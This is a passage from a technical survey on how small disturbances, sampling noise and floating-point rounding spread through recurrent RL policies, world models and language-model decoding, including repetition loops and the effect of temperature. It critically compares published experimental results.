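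For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent was 0.161 per step. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps. The gap can't grow forever, because the runs stay within a limited region of states. A robot may keep walking in both runs but with its legs in different positions. The average reward can be high even when individual runs go badly. For one SAC walker, tiny differences in the starting state greatly changed the total reward.

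Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty during training. They sampled three possible futures from a noisy world model, all from the same starting point, and the penalty discouraged policies under which those futures spread apart. The exponent for the standing walker fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but the exponent for the walking task fell only to 0.141, and the exponent for swinging up a pole rose from 0.015 to 0.024. When Gaussian noise was added to the observations, the penalty improved performance in four of six tasks.

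In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute much of the chaos to the reward. A walking reward may specify the torso's height, angle and speed but leave the limbs free, so nothing corrects differences in how the limbs move. They retrained existing policies to follow one successful run in every observed dimension. On a simulated humanoid's walking task, SAC's exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, so a small gap between runs took about 200 steps to double instead of about 4. Its reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Before retraining, PPO had an exponent of only 0.012 on that task, but it failed to walk and scored only 28.

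Differences between the tasks may explain why these exponents are not negative like those in the mazes and arcade games. In a maze, a small disturbance often disappears because it doesn't change the chosen move. A walker moves continuously, so every small difference carries through to its movements, and contact with the ground can enlarge it.

### Random and deterministic parts of a world model

PlaNet, a world model that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, and the later Dreamer models divide the latent state into two parts. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, describe the design. The deterministic part is a recurrent summary of the past:

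h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

Here a is the action and z is the random part. The model draws z(t) from a distribution that depends on h(t) and the current observation, or, when it predicts ahead without an observation, from one that depends on h(t) alone. The deterministic path can carry information over many steps, while the random part allows for several possible futures. But each z also feeds into the next h, so noise reaches both parts in a long prediction.

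Fang and colleagues studied errors made by the encoder, the network that turns an observation into z. They distinguish errors that average to zero from errors with drift, which push the state in a consistent direction. Drift accumulates faster. If a model keeps 90% of its state at each step, independent zero-mean errors with standard deviation 0.1 eventually give the state a standard deviation of 0.23, while a constant error of 0.1 eventually shifts it by 1.0. Averaging over many runs cancels the zero-mean errors but doesn't remove the shift.

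They showed mathematically that small errors without drift can act during training as a penalty on weights that pass disturbances on, much like the effect Lim and colleagues found for recurrent networks. Drift adds terms that can push training in the wrong direction. To limit both effects, they penalized the size of the model's Jacobian, the table of slopes for how strongly each output responds to each input.

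They then added artificial errors to the encoder's output during training and measured the reward of the resulting agents.

| Task and added error | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, no drift, variance 5 | 43 | 966 |
| Walker, drift 0 to 5, variance 0 to 5 | 495 | 912 |
| Quadruped, no drift, variance 0.1 | 476 | 889 |
| Quadruped, drift 0 to 5, variance 0 to 5 | 33 | 959 |

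Errors without drift damaged the unpenalized walker more than errors with drift did, probably because their variance was larger. For the quadruped, the variance was much smaller in the test without drift. Because the variance differed along with the drift, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift, but it shows that the penalty protected the agents from both kinds of error.

The penalty also helped when the researchers disturbed the images after training. With strong noise over the whole image, the walker's reward was 619 with the penalty and 333 without it, though the two models were equal on clean images. But when gravity was reduced from 9.8 to 6, the quadruped did better without the penalty, with a reward of 875 compared with 753.

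The evidence that modest errors improve robustness is weaker. Fang and colleagues support this claim by varying the batch size, the number of examples used for each training update. Batch sizes of 16 and 32 both did better than 8 and 64 in five of six tests with disturbed images. But batch size changes the noise in the weight updates, not the noise in the latent state.

### Flow-JEPA

In *Flow-JEPA*, Huo, Song and Luo (2026) compared a deterministic world model with one that starts from noise. The deterministic model, LeWorldModel, predicts one latent state, then uses it as input to predict the next. Flow-JEPA starts with Gaussian noise in place of five future states and gradually transforms it into a prediction of all five together. It is trained on many mixtures of noise and correct future states, and learns the direction from the noise to the correct states.

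An agent used each model to plan in four tasks involving navigation, reaching or moving objects. The researchers placed a patch of random noise in the background of the images, away from the agent and the objects. The patch lowered average success from 86% to 67% with LeWorldModel and from 92% to 86% with Flow-JEPA.

The improvement varied by task. Success under noise rose from 58% to 90% when the agent had to push a T-shaped block, but only from 58% to 66% when it had to move a cube. The smaller difference could easily be chance, with only 50 attempts per model. On the reaching task, Flow-JEPA also did better at every patch size and noise strength tested.

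Noise may not explain the difference between LeWorldModel and Flow-JEPA. LeWorldModel feeds its own predictions back in, so an early error can grow. Flow-JEPA avoids this by predicting all five states together, which a deterministic model could also do. Separating the two explanations would require testing a deterministic model that predicts all five states together and a noisy model that feeds its predictions back in.

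| Success with noisy images | One state at a time | All five states together |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 67% (LeWorldModel) | Not tested |
| Trained from noise | Not tested | 86% (Flow-JEPA) |

Huo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the two changes. The image noise was also random, so the results don't show how Flow-JEPA would respond to an attacker.

### The missing comparison

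Matched comparisons of deterministic and stochastic recurrent policies appear to be very rare. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) tested recurrent versions of TD3, which is deterministic, and PPO, which is stochastic. Under partial observation, TD3 scored 380 and PPO scored 308. But the two algorithms also learn in different ways, so the gap can't be attributed to random actions.

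A bachelor's thesis by Rodić (2025), *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, comes closer to a controlled design, although it varies a different kind of noise. Rodić trained PPO agents with and without memory, and with and without noise on the observations. On a pole-balancing task without test noise, memory alone lowered the score by 229 points out of nearly 500. At the highest noise level, it raised the score by 132, from about 160. In a driving task at that noise level, the memoryless agent scored about 10 after ordinary training and over 18 after training with noise. All the agents used PPO, so the thesis can't show whether random actions help.

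The evidence on whether random actions damp or amplify disturbances in a recurrent policy is indirect. It consists of a three-state example without memory and experiments that disturbed the hidden state but did not repeat the disturbance with both sampled and likeliest actions. For noise added to an agent's hidden state during use, the nearest evidence comes from classifiers, whose outputs do not affect their later inputs. A direct test of random actions would need little compute. Researchers could run one trained recurrent policy with and without a given disturbance to its hidden state, first sampling its actions and then taking the likeliest action at every step. The sampled runs would need the same random draws with and without the disturbance.

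## How a small change spreads through generated text

A language model generates text in a loop much like an agent's, except that it responds to its own earlier words instead of its surroundings. A disturbance can affect later steps by persisting in the hidden states that the model computes from the earlier text, or by changing a token, which then becomes part of the input to every later step.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and shared noise

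Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The usual rule for turning these scores into probabilities is the softmax. If token i has the score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the differences between the probabilities, and a high one evens them out. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability. Greedy decoding is this limit: it always takes the top-scoring token and makes no random draw.

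*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) replays a text with a change in it, using a sampling method that keeps the noise separate from the scores. At each step, the method draws a random number g(i) from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) for every candidate token i. It then chooses the token with the largest value of z(i) + T g(i), where z(i) is the token's score and T is the temperature. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Saving the values of g and reusing them after changing the text allows a comparison of the two versions under the same noise. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) points out that without shared draws, replies can contradict each other even when the model's probabilities are similar.

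In the formula z(i) + T g(i), the temperature T scales the noise, but it also sets how strongly a change in the scores affects the choice. If there are two tokens and the more likely one has probability p, a small change in the gap between their scores changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much. With shared noise, the size of this change in p is also the probability that the chosen token changes.

| Temperature | Probability of a token that leads by 1 | Sensitivity at a lead of 1 | Sensitivity at a tie |
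|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.025 | 0.025 |

As with the agents' actions in the previous section, sampling spreads the risk of a changed choice over many steps, while greedy decoding concentrates it at near-ties. When one token's score leads by 1, a disturbance that shifts the gap by 0.01 changes the sampled choice about once in 500 draws at a temperature of 1, and never changes the greedy choice. At a near-tie, the same disturbance can change the greedy choice every time.

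### Latent and visible divergence

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tracked how small disturbances spread through a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding. They added a tiny random change to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, and compared the resulting runs.

About 90% of the pairs of runs went through the same two stages. At first, both runs produced identical tokens, and the disturbance showed only in the hidden states, where the gap sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the disturbance made the runs produce different tokens. From there each run was continuing a different text, and the hidden states separated quickly until the gap levelled off.

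The disturbance can travel from the prompt to that later step only through attention, the one part of this kind of model that carries information between positions. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once because the disturbed prompt tokens dominated the window. With medium windows, the runs again did not diverge, because the first generated tokens were the same in both and had replaced the disturbed prompt once they filled the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed within the window, and the runs diverged after a delay.

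A disturbance can disappear when the original and disturbed runs generate identical tokens, provided its source is no longer in the model's context. An ordinary chatbot usually keeps the whole prompt in context, so a small change to the prompt can still affect any later choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

Jaca and colleagues describe this behaviour as chaotic but acknowledge that exponential curves fit their data badly. A Lyapunov exponent, which describes steady growth, is a poor fit because the gap often shrinks for a while and then jumps, by an amount that depends on which two tokens were competing rather than on the size of the original disturbance. The researchers prefer to count the tokens until the first difference. All their disturbance tests used greedy decoding, so the results don't show whether sampling would make that difference appear earlier or later.

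Some disturbances are so small that rounding erases them. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the embeddings of two larger models by amounts close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Most of the smallest changes left the final hidden state bit-for-bit identical. The few that survived rounding grew through the layers by a similar factor, whatever their direction. For much larger changes, rounding no longer mattered, and the factor depended on direction.

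To see the effect on the output, Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied, then varied it over a grid with steps of one ten-billionth. About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different top tokens, with no smooth border between them. Because the near-tie was chosen deliberately, this figure measures how erratic the output is near a tie, not how often near-ties occur.

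### Fitted contraction in long texts

Horváth made the largest attempt to measure damping in sampled text. He had nine models continue 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, news articles and synthetic text, each for 1,000 tokens at nine temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Every ten tokens, he recorded a hidden state from near the end of the network and scaled it to length 1. He then averaged the distance between pairs of texts and fitted the contraction factor λ and the added separation ε from the noise-floor bound, which give a long-run gap of ε/(1 − λ).

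| Model | Temperatures | λ (per ten tokens) | ε | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 to 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 to 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The Llama rows don't by themselves settle whether noise damps differences. At high temperature, old differences fade faster, but new ones also arrive faster. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is 0.51 under greedy decoding, rises to about 0.7 at a temperature of 0.3 and stays there at higher temperatures, so any changes in λ and ε roughly cancel.

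I don't think the numbers can bear that reading, and Horváth himself gives most of the reasons.

The paired texts start from different prompts, so the fit doesn't track a small disturbance. Even under greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-1B has an ε of 0.15 and a long-run gap of 0.57, more than 60% of its gap at high temperature.

The fit also covers mostly the flat stretch after the early decline, where λ mainly measures how much of a random fluctuation in the average distance persists to the next measurement. Sampling may make these fluctuations briefer, which would lower λ without damping anything. For GPT-2 at high temperature, λ is about zero. Taken literally, that would mean every distance falls to zero within ten tokens, but the average distance stayed at 0.26.

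Horváth tested small disturbances by swapping two words in each prompt, generating ten altered versions, and computing a sensitivity measure resembling a Lyapunov exponent. The measure agrees fairly well with the logarithm of λ, but the calculation guarantees part of that agreement because it subtracts the fitted ε from each new gap before computing the growth rate. For example, if a gap stays at 0.91 and ε is 0.66, the measure is ln((0.91 − 0.66)/0.91), or about −1.3, which looks like strong damping even though the gap never shrank.

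In several models, texts generated from different prompts stay further apart in the hidden states at higher temperatures. This does not show whether a disturbance fades. To test that, an experimenter would need to change one prompt slightly and reuse the same Gumbel draws.

### Temperature without randomness

Even that experiment would not separate the effects of temperature and randomness, since raising T changes the probabilities as well as the noise. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a loop that has a temperature but no random draws. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector. The loop then averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. This expected embedding replaces the old vector. If "cat" has a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the next vector is 70% of the "cat"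 vector plus 30% of the "dog" vector.

A tiny gap between two runs of this loop is multiplied at each step by the derivative

(1/T) × C × J

J describes how much the network's final hidden state moves when its input moves. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out the likely tokens are. This form applies to models that use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them. With only two tokens a distance D apart, C/T is p(1 − p)/T times D², so the sensitivity from the table above here acts as a growth factor.

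Very high temperature guarantees damping. Numbers confined to an interval of width D have a variance of at most D²/4. Let D be the largest distance between any two embeddings, L the largest possible stretch by the network, and T the temperature. The variance bound then implies that one step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most D²L/(4T). Above T = D²L/4 this factor is below 1, so every gap shrinks and all runs end at the same point. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, D is 1.21 and Jones found values of L as high as 154,000, so the guarantee holds only above a temperature of about 56,000, far higher than anyone uses. In his sweeps of the unmodified models, the highest temperature at which he found chaos was about 1.9.

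At very low temperature, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, and C shrinks faster than 1/T grows, so gaps also shrink, except when the top tokens are nearly tied. In four sweeps, Jones found chaos at intermediate temperatures, from about 0.6 to 1.9, interrupted by ranges in which the loop settled into repeating text.

Temperature alone can therefore switch a loop between damping and amplification, without any randomness. Jones says the result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because ordinary text grows while this loop's input stays the same length. The loop also passes on every tiny change in the probabilities through the expected embedding, whereas a chosen token passes on a change only when it leads to a different choice.

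### Rounding as a disturbance

These effects can occur without a deliberate disturbance, because rounding in computer arithmetic introduces small differences. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, since each small addition rounds away, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. The order in which graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers depends partly on the shape of the data. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when a server processes it in a batch with other users' prompts than when it processes it alone.

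Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in float64, a format with about 16 significant digits. He changed only how the computer grouped the loops into batches, which slightly alters the rounding. The two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When he kept the data shapes fixed, every loop repeated exactly. The rounding differences were tiny in both groups, so the outcome depended on whether the loop amplified or damped them. In bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, the two runs of nearly every loop diverged within a step or two, even for periodic loops. Each step adds a large new rounding difference, so the gap between runs can't shrink below a certain level even in loops that damp it.

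Ordinary greedy decoding has the same problem. A 2025 report by H. He and Thinking Machines Lab, cited by Jaca and colleagues, linked divergent outputs to batching and floating-point arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in bfloat16, over 90% of its answers to a set of maths problems diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. In one example, the two leading tokens were nearly tied, with "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

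The model's accuracy on the AIME'24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was 1 point.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on fixed texts in a 16-bit format, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing.

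Even a low rate of token changes can affect many answers. In a version of the model fine-tuned on school maths and run in bfloat16, batching changed 197 tokens over 256 answers, an average of 0.77 per answer. If these changes are randomly distributed, 1 − e^(−0.77), or 54%, of the answers should contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the answers diverged.

The rates depend on details that few people report. The same researchers found that batching had no effect on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but altered the score gap at over half the steps on 256-token texts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case in which one prompt produced the same text alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different text from token 58 on in a batch of 8. Someone who tested only the sizes that showed no change would have wrongly concluded that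 the system was deterministic.

### Changed words and changed answers

Two generated texts can diverge and still reach the same final answer. When Jones changed the batch size from 16 to 8, Qwen2.5-7B's final answers under ordinary greedy decoding changed on only 2.3% of 256 school maths problems.

He also tested three reasoning models that sampled their tokens. He tied the random draws to the step number, so both runs received the same noise as long as they stayed aligned. The batch change altered between 10% and 22% of their answers, but none in the 477 cases where both runs finished within their length limits. That looks like recovery from a disturbance, though the problems the models finished early may simply have been easy. With a longer limit, one of the models still changed 17% of its answers.

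Benchmark scores vary less when the tester averages many sampled answers. Yuan and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, and the standard deviation across set-ups fell from 9 points under greedy decoding to 0.4. Averaging 64 independent runs would by itself cut the standard deviation eightfold, so this result is not evidence that a single sampled answer is less sensitive to small changes.

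The rounding differences can be removed, but the methods have drawbacks. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Special GPU routines can keep the order of addition the same for any batch, but they also slow the model down. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained their model to widen the score gap between its top token and the next. Divergence fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the remaining changes still happened at score gaps as wide as before.

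A same-noise comparison on a language model requires keeping both the seed and the batch the same. The simplest check is to run the undisturbed prompt twice and confirm that the texts match.

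## Temperature, repetition loops and reasoning errors

A disturbance can also come from the model's own output, such as a wrong step in a proof. Greedy decoding allows only one continuation, so if that continuation repeats the mistake, the model can't recover. Sampling sometimes produces a different continuation that avoids the mistake, but it also introduces new mistakes into text that was going well. Whether sampling damps or amplifies errors depends on which happens more often.

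This is easiest to measure in repetition loops, where a model writes the same phrase or sentence again and again, often until it reaches its length limit. The text inside a loop is completely predictable, so one greedy run is enough to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature.

### The chance of leaving a loop

Suppose that at every word, the repeated word's score leads its only rival's by Δ. Under the softmax rule, the chance of drawing the rival at temperature T is

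e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

When this chance is small, it is almost exactly e^(−Δ/T). Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that this is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use to describe how heat speeds up a reaction. The score gap takes the place of the energy barrier. For a constant gap of 5, the law gives:

| Temperature | Chance of escape per word | Chance of escape within 1,000 words |
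|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.079% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 99.9% |

Doubling the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes a model almost 150 times as likely to escape a repetition loop at each word. The chance of escape also grows with the length of the text, reaching 36% over 10,000 words at a temperature of 0.5.

In real loops the gap grows, because each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context and the model becomes more confident that the phrase will come again. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small open models, continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap in a loop was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single rival and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of escaping at the point with the smallest gap therefore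 falls from 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%.

The escape probabilities followed the law closely, and the gaps Farid calculated from them were typically within 7% of the true values. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because the law follows from the softmax. The more informative finding is that the gap levelled off in most loops, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. If the gap kept growing by a fixed amount per cycle, a sampled text might never leave the loop. When the gap levels off, sampling always escapes eventually, though this may happen long after the text has reached its length limit. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of ending within one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

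The hidden states also settle. In GPT-2, the distance between states one cycle apart shrank from 51% of a state's length in the first cycle to about 1% in the twelfth. This looks like the damping that earlier sections treated as recovery, but here the states are settling into the mistake.

### When the sampler removes the exit

Deployed models often draw from a shortened list of tokens, usually chosen by top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, such as 90%. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that once the repeated token alone has 90% of the probability, top-p discards every other token and the chance of escaping the loop is zero. In the worked example, this happens at every temperature below about 2.3. At a temperature of 1, top-p lowers the chance of escape within 1,000 words from 99.9% to zero.

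That threshold assumes that the software applies the temperature before it shortens the list of candidate tokens. If it shortens the list first, as llama.cpp does by default, raising the temperature can't restore an exit that the shortening removed. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no exit during the last ten repetitions, whereas every passage had one under pure sampling.

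Another approach is to lower the scores of tokens that would extend a repetition, which shrinks the gap without adding noise. A penalty with a fixed maximum fails once the gap exceeds that maximum. The widely used DRY penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated stretch, but to protect formatting it stops counting at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In lists and structured data these marks appear every few tokens, so the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that continued despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without such a mark.

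They then added a penalty based on the number of repetitions instead of their length. In 1,800 structured texts, it cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero. DRY's own length rule also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Replacing that rule with the count avoided the loss and left one text at the limit.

### Why adjusting the temperature did not help

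Farid also measured how much of the sampled text was usable. He counted a text as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages did, and as incoherent if a second model gave it a lower average probability than it gave 90% of human passages. Neither test measures meaning. By these measures, GPT-2 did best at a temperature of 0.8, where 82% of its texts were coherent. At 0.6 and 0.9, the share was below 25%.

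A controller that heats the model only when it loops ought to do better than any fixed temperature. Farid tried three:

- Raising the temperature on detecting a loop, then lowering it again. With a base temperature of 0.3, the share of texts that ended in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% were still repetitive.
- Deleting the loop back to its first token, banning that token there and sampling again. At a temperature of 0.5 this removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
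- Adjusting the temperature after every token in response to recent repetition and surprise. Depending on the starting temperature, between 21% and 83% of texts were coherent, so the best result only matched a constant 0.8.

Farid argues that the controllers act on the noise, while the repeated text in the context keeps the model looping. This fits the first controller, because the repeated phrases are still in the context when the temperature drops. It fits the second less well, because that controller deletes the loop. The problem there may be the base temperature of 0.5, at which GPT-2's text is mostly repetitive anyway.

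### Errors learned in training

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more room to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME maths competition. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) appeared in it at least 20 times.

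Pipis and colleagues found that every model they tested looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, the larger model QwQ-32B whose answers it had learned from, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as its teacher, so they attribute the difference to errors in what the student learned. The student also looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems, compared with 13% for easy ones.

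In one case, the teacher continued the student's text greedily from just before the student's final loop, and it made progress without getting stuck. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can recover without any randomness if its probabilities are good enough.

To study the causes, they trained small networks to walk through a graph. The start node leads to a hub with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, while picking the right branch is very hard. A network that can't tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14. That is less than the 0.3 for jumping back, which becomes the most likely move at the hub. Under greedy decoding, the trained network shuttled between the start and the hub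 and reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a branch.

Under the idealized probabilities, the chance of leaving the hub on one visit is zero with greedy decoding, 10% at a temperature of 0.2, 52% at 0.5 and 70% at 1. But only one exit in five leads to the goal at any of these temperatures, and the trained network's success rate did stay close to 20%. In another version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches and came back. The network trained on these walks succeeded 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but its own walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

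Temperature worked much better when the learned errors were small. In a third version, each training walk took a branch at random, with equal probability, and went back to the start after a wrong one. The network learned this almost correctly, but with slight, persistent biases. The branch it rated most likely stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding turned those biases into loops and succeeded 44% of the time. Success was about 99% at every positive temperature tested, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in a real answer, where the model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

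They call raising the temperature a stopgap because it reduces loops without repairing the learned errors. Among the real models, the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even though the loops had largely gone.

Some models keep looping at moderate temperatures. In *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20,000 long reasoning chains and sampled from them at a temperature of 0.6. When they updated all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model, 56% of its answers ran past the limit of 32,000 tokens, which they use as a measure of looping. At the same temperature, training a smaller set of added weights instead lowered this to 32%, and also adding a component that mixes each token's representation with the previous one's lowered it to 28%.

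### Compression as a permanent disturbance

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits reduces the memory needed to run it, but rounds every weight. With two bits, each weight is rounded to one of only four levels. The model uses the rounded weights at every step, so this disturbance persists, unlike a mistyped word, which can drop out of the context window.

In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed two Qwen3 models from 16 bits to two. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 65% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 17% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Many of the failures were loops in which the model either never reached an answer or kept checking and restating one it had already given.

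| Two-bit model | Decoding | Correct | Looped | Hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Greedy | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Temperature 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Greedy | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Temperature 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

Sampling clearly reduced looping in the larger model. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because it amounts to 22 problems in a single run, about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. Temperature made almost no difference for the smaller model. The comparison did not include the uncompressed models, so it can't show whether sampling offsets the effect of compression or would have helped just as much without it.

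Going back to the undamaged weights helped far more. Alimaskina and colleagues stopped each run when it began to loop. They kept the model's answer if it had already given one, and otherwise reran the problem on the 16-bit model. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 17% to 74%.

### The cost of unlikely words

The calculation for escaping a loop also applies to text that is going well. If the right word's logit is 5 higher than that of a single wrong alternative at every step, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks at least one wrong word in 99.9% of 1,000-word texts. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so in only 4%. A real vocabulary has many thousands of wrong words, and although each may be very unlikely, their combined probability grows as the temperature rises.

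Truncation rules exist to cut off this tail. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. In one test, they hid 16 labelled values in novels and asked the model for each one. The last column shows the share retrieved from one-million-token texts at a temperature of 1.5. The columns before it come from a separate writing test.

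| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Median number at temperature 1 | Median number at temperature 2 | Values retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | All | All | All | 48% |
| Top-p | The likeliest, up to 90% of the probability | 2 | About 90,000 | 59% |
| Min-p | Those at least a tenth as likely as the top token | 1 | 14 | 73% |
| Top-nσ | Those with scores within one standard deviation of the top score | 1 | 1 | 75% |
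| P-less | Those at least as likely as two random draws are to match | 1 | 21 | 78% |

At a temperature of 1, the model retrieved about the same share under each rule. Roush and colleagues suggest that the model gives its answer a lower probability in a longer text, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The damage was worse for coding agents, where one garbled command can end the attempt. At a temperature of 2, agents using top-p fixed none of 100 software issues, while agents using top-nσ fixed between 46 and 62, depending on the model.

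The strict rules prevented harm from high temperatures, but raising the temperature brought no clear gain in these tests. These rules also keep just one token at a typical step, and when that happens at every step of a loop, sampling can't break the loop. Top-nσ is an extreme case because the set of tokens it keeps doesn't change with temperature. If a loop has no exit under top-nσ at one temperature, it has none at any temperature.

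### Small differences in accuracy

Between temperatures of 0 and 1, differences in accuracy are often too small to interpret. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems using two kinds of prompt, each with reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 156 answers at each temperature. The model got 49 right at temperature 0, 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.7 and 46 at 1.

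Salah and Muneer read this as a sign that some randomness helps. But the largest difference between counts here is 4, which chance alone could explain. With about 31% of answers correct, each count has a standard deviation of nearly 6, and the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 8. Detecting a true difference in accuracy of two percentage points between two temperatures would take over 4,000 independent answers at each.

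The paper's most striking figure has the same weakness. The benefit of the reasoning mode appears to grow from 6-fold at temperature 0 to 14-fold at temperature 1. But the model's score with reasoning barely changed, from 42 to 43 correct answers out of 78. The ratio rose because the score without reasoning fell from 7 to 3.

### Voting over several answers

Self-consistency means sampling several answers and taking the most common one, so the result doesn't depend on a single run recovering from an error. It needs some randomness, because greedy decoding would normally give the same answer every time.

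Let p be the probability that one sample gives a particular answer, and let c be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of n samples that give the answer serves as a measure of confidence in it. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, show that the average squared error of this confidence is

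p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

The first term comes from random sampling and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the model's probabilities, and extra samples don't change it.

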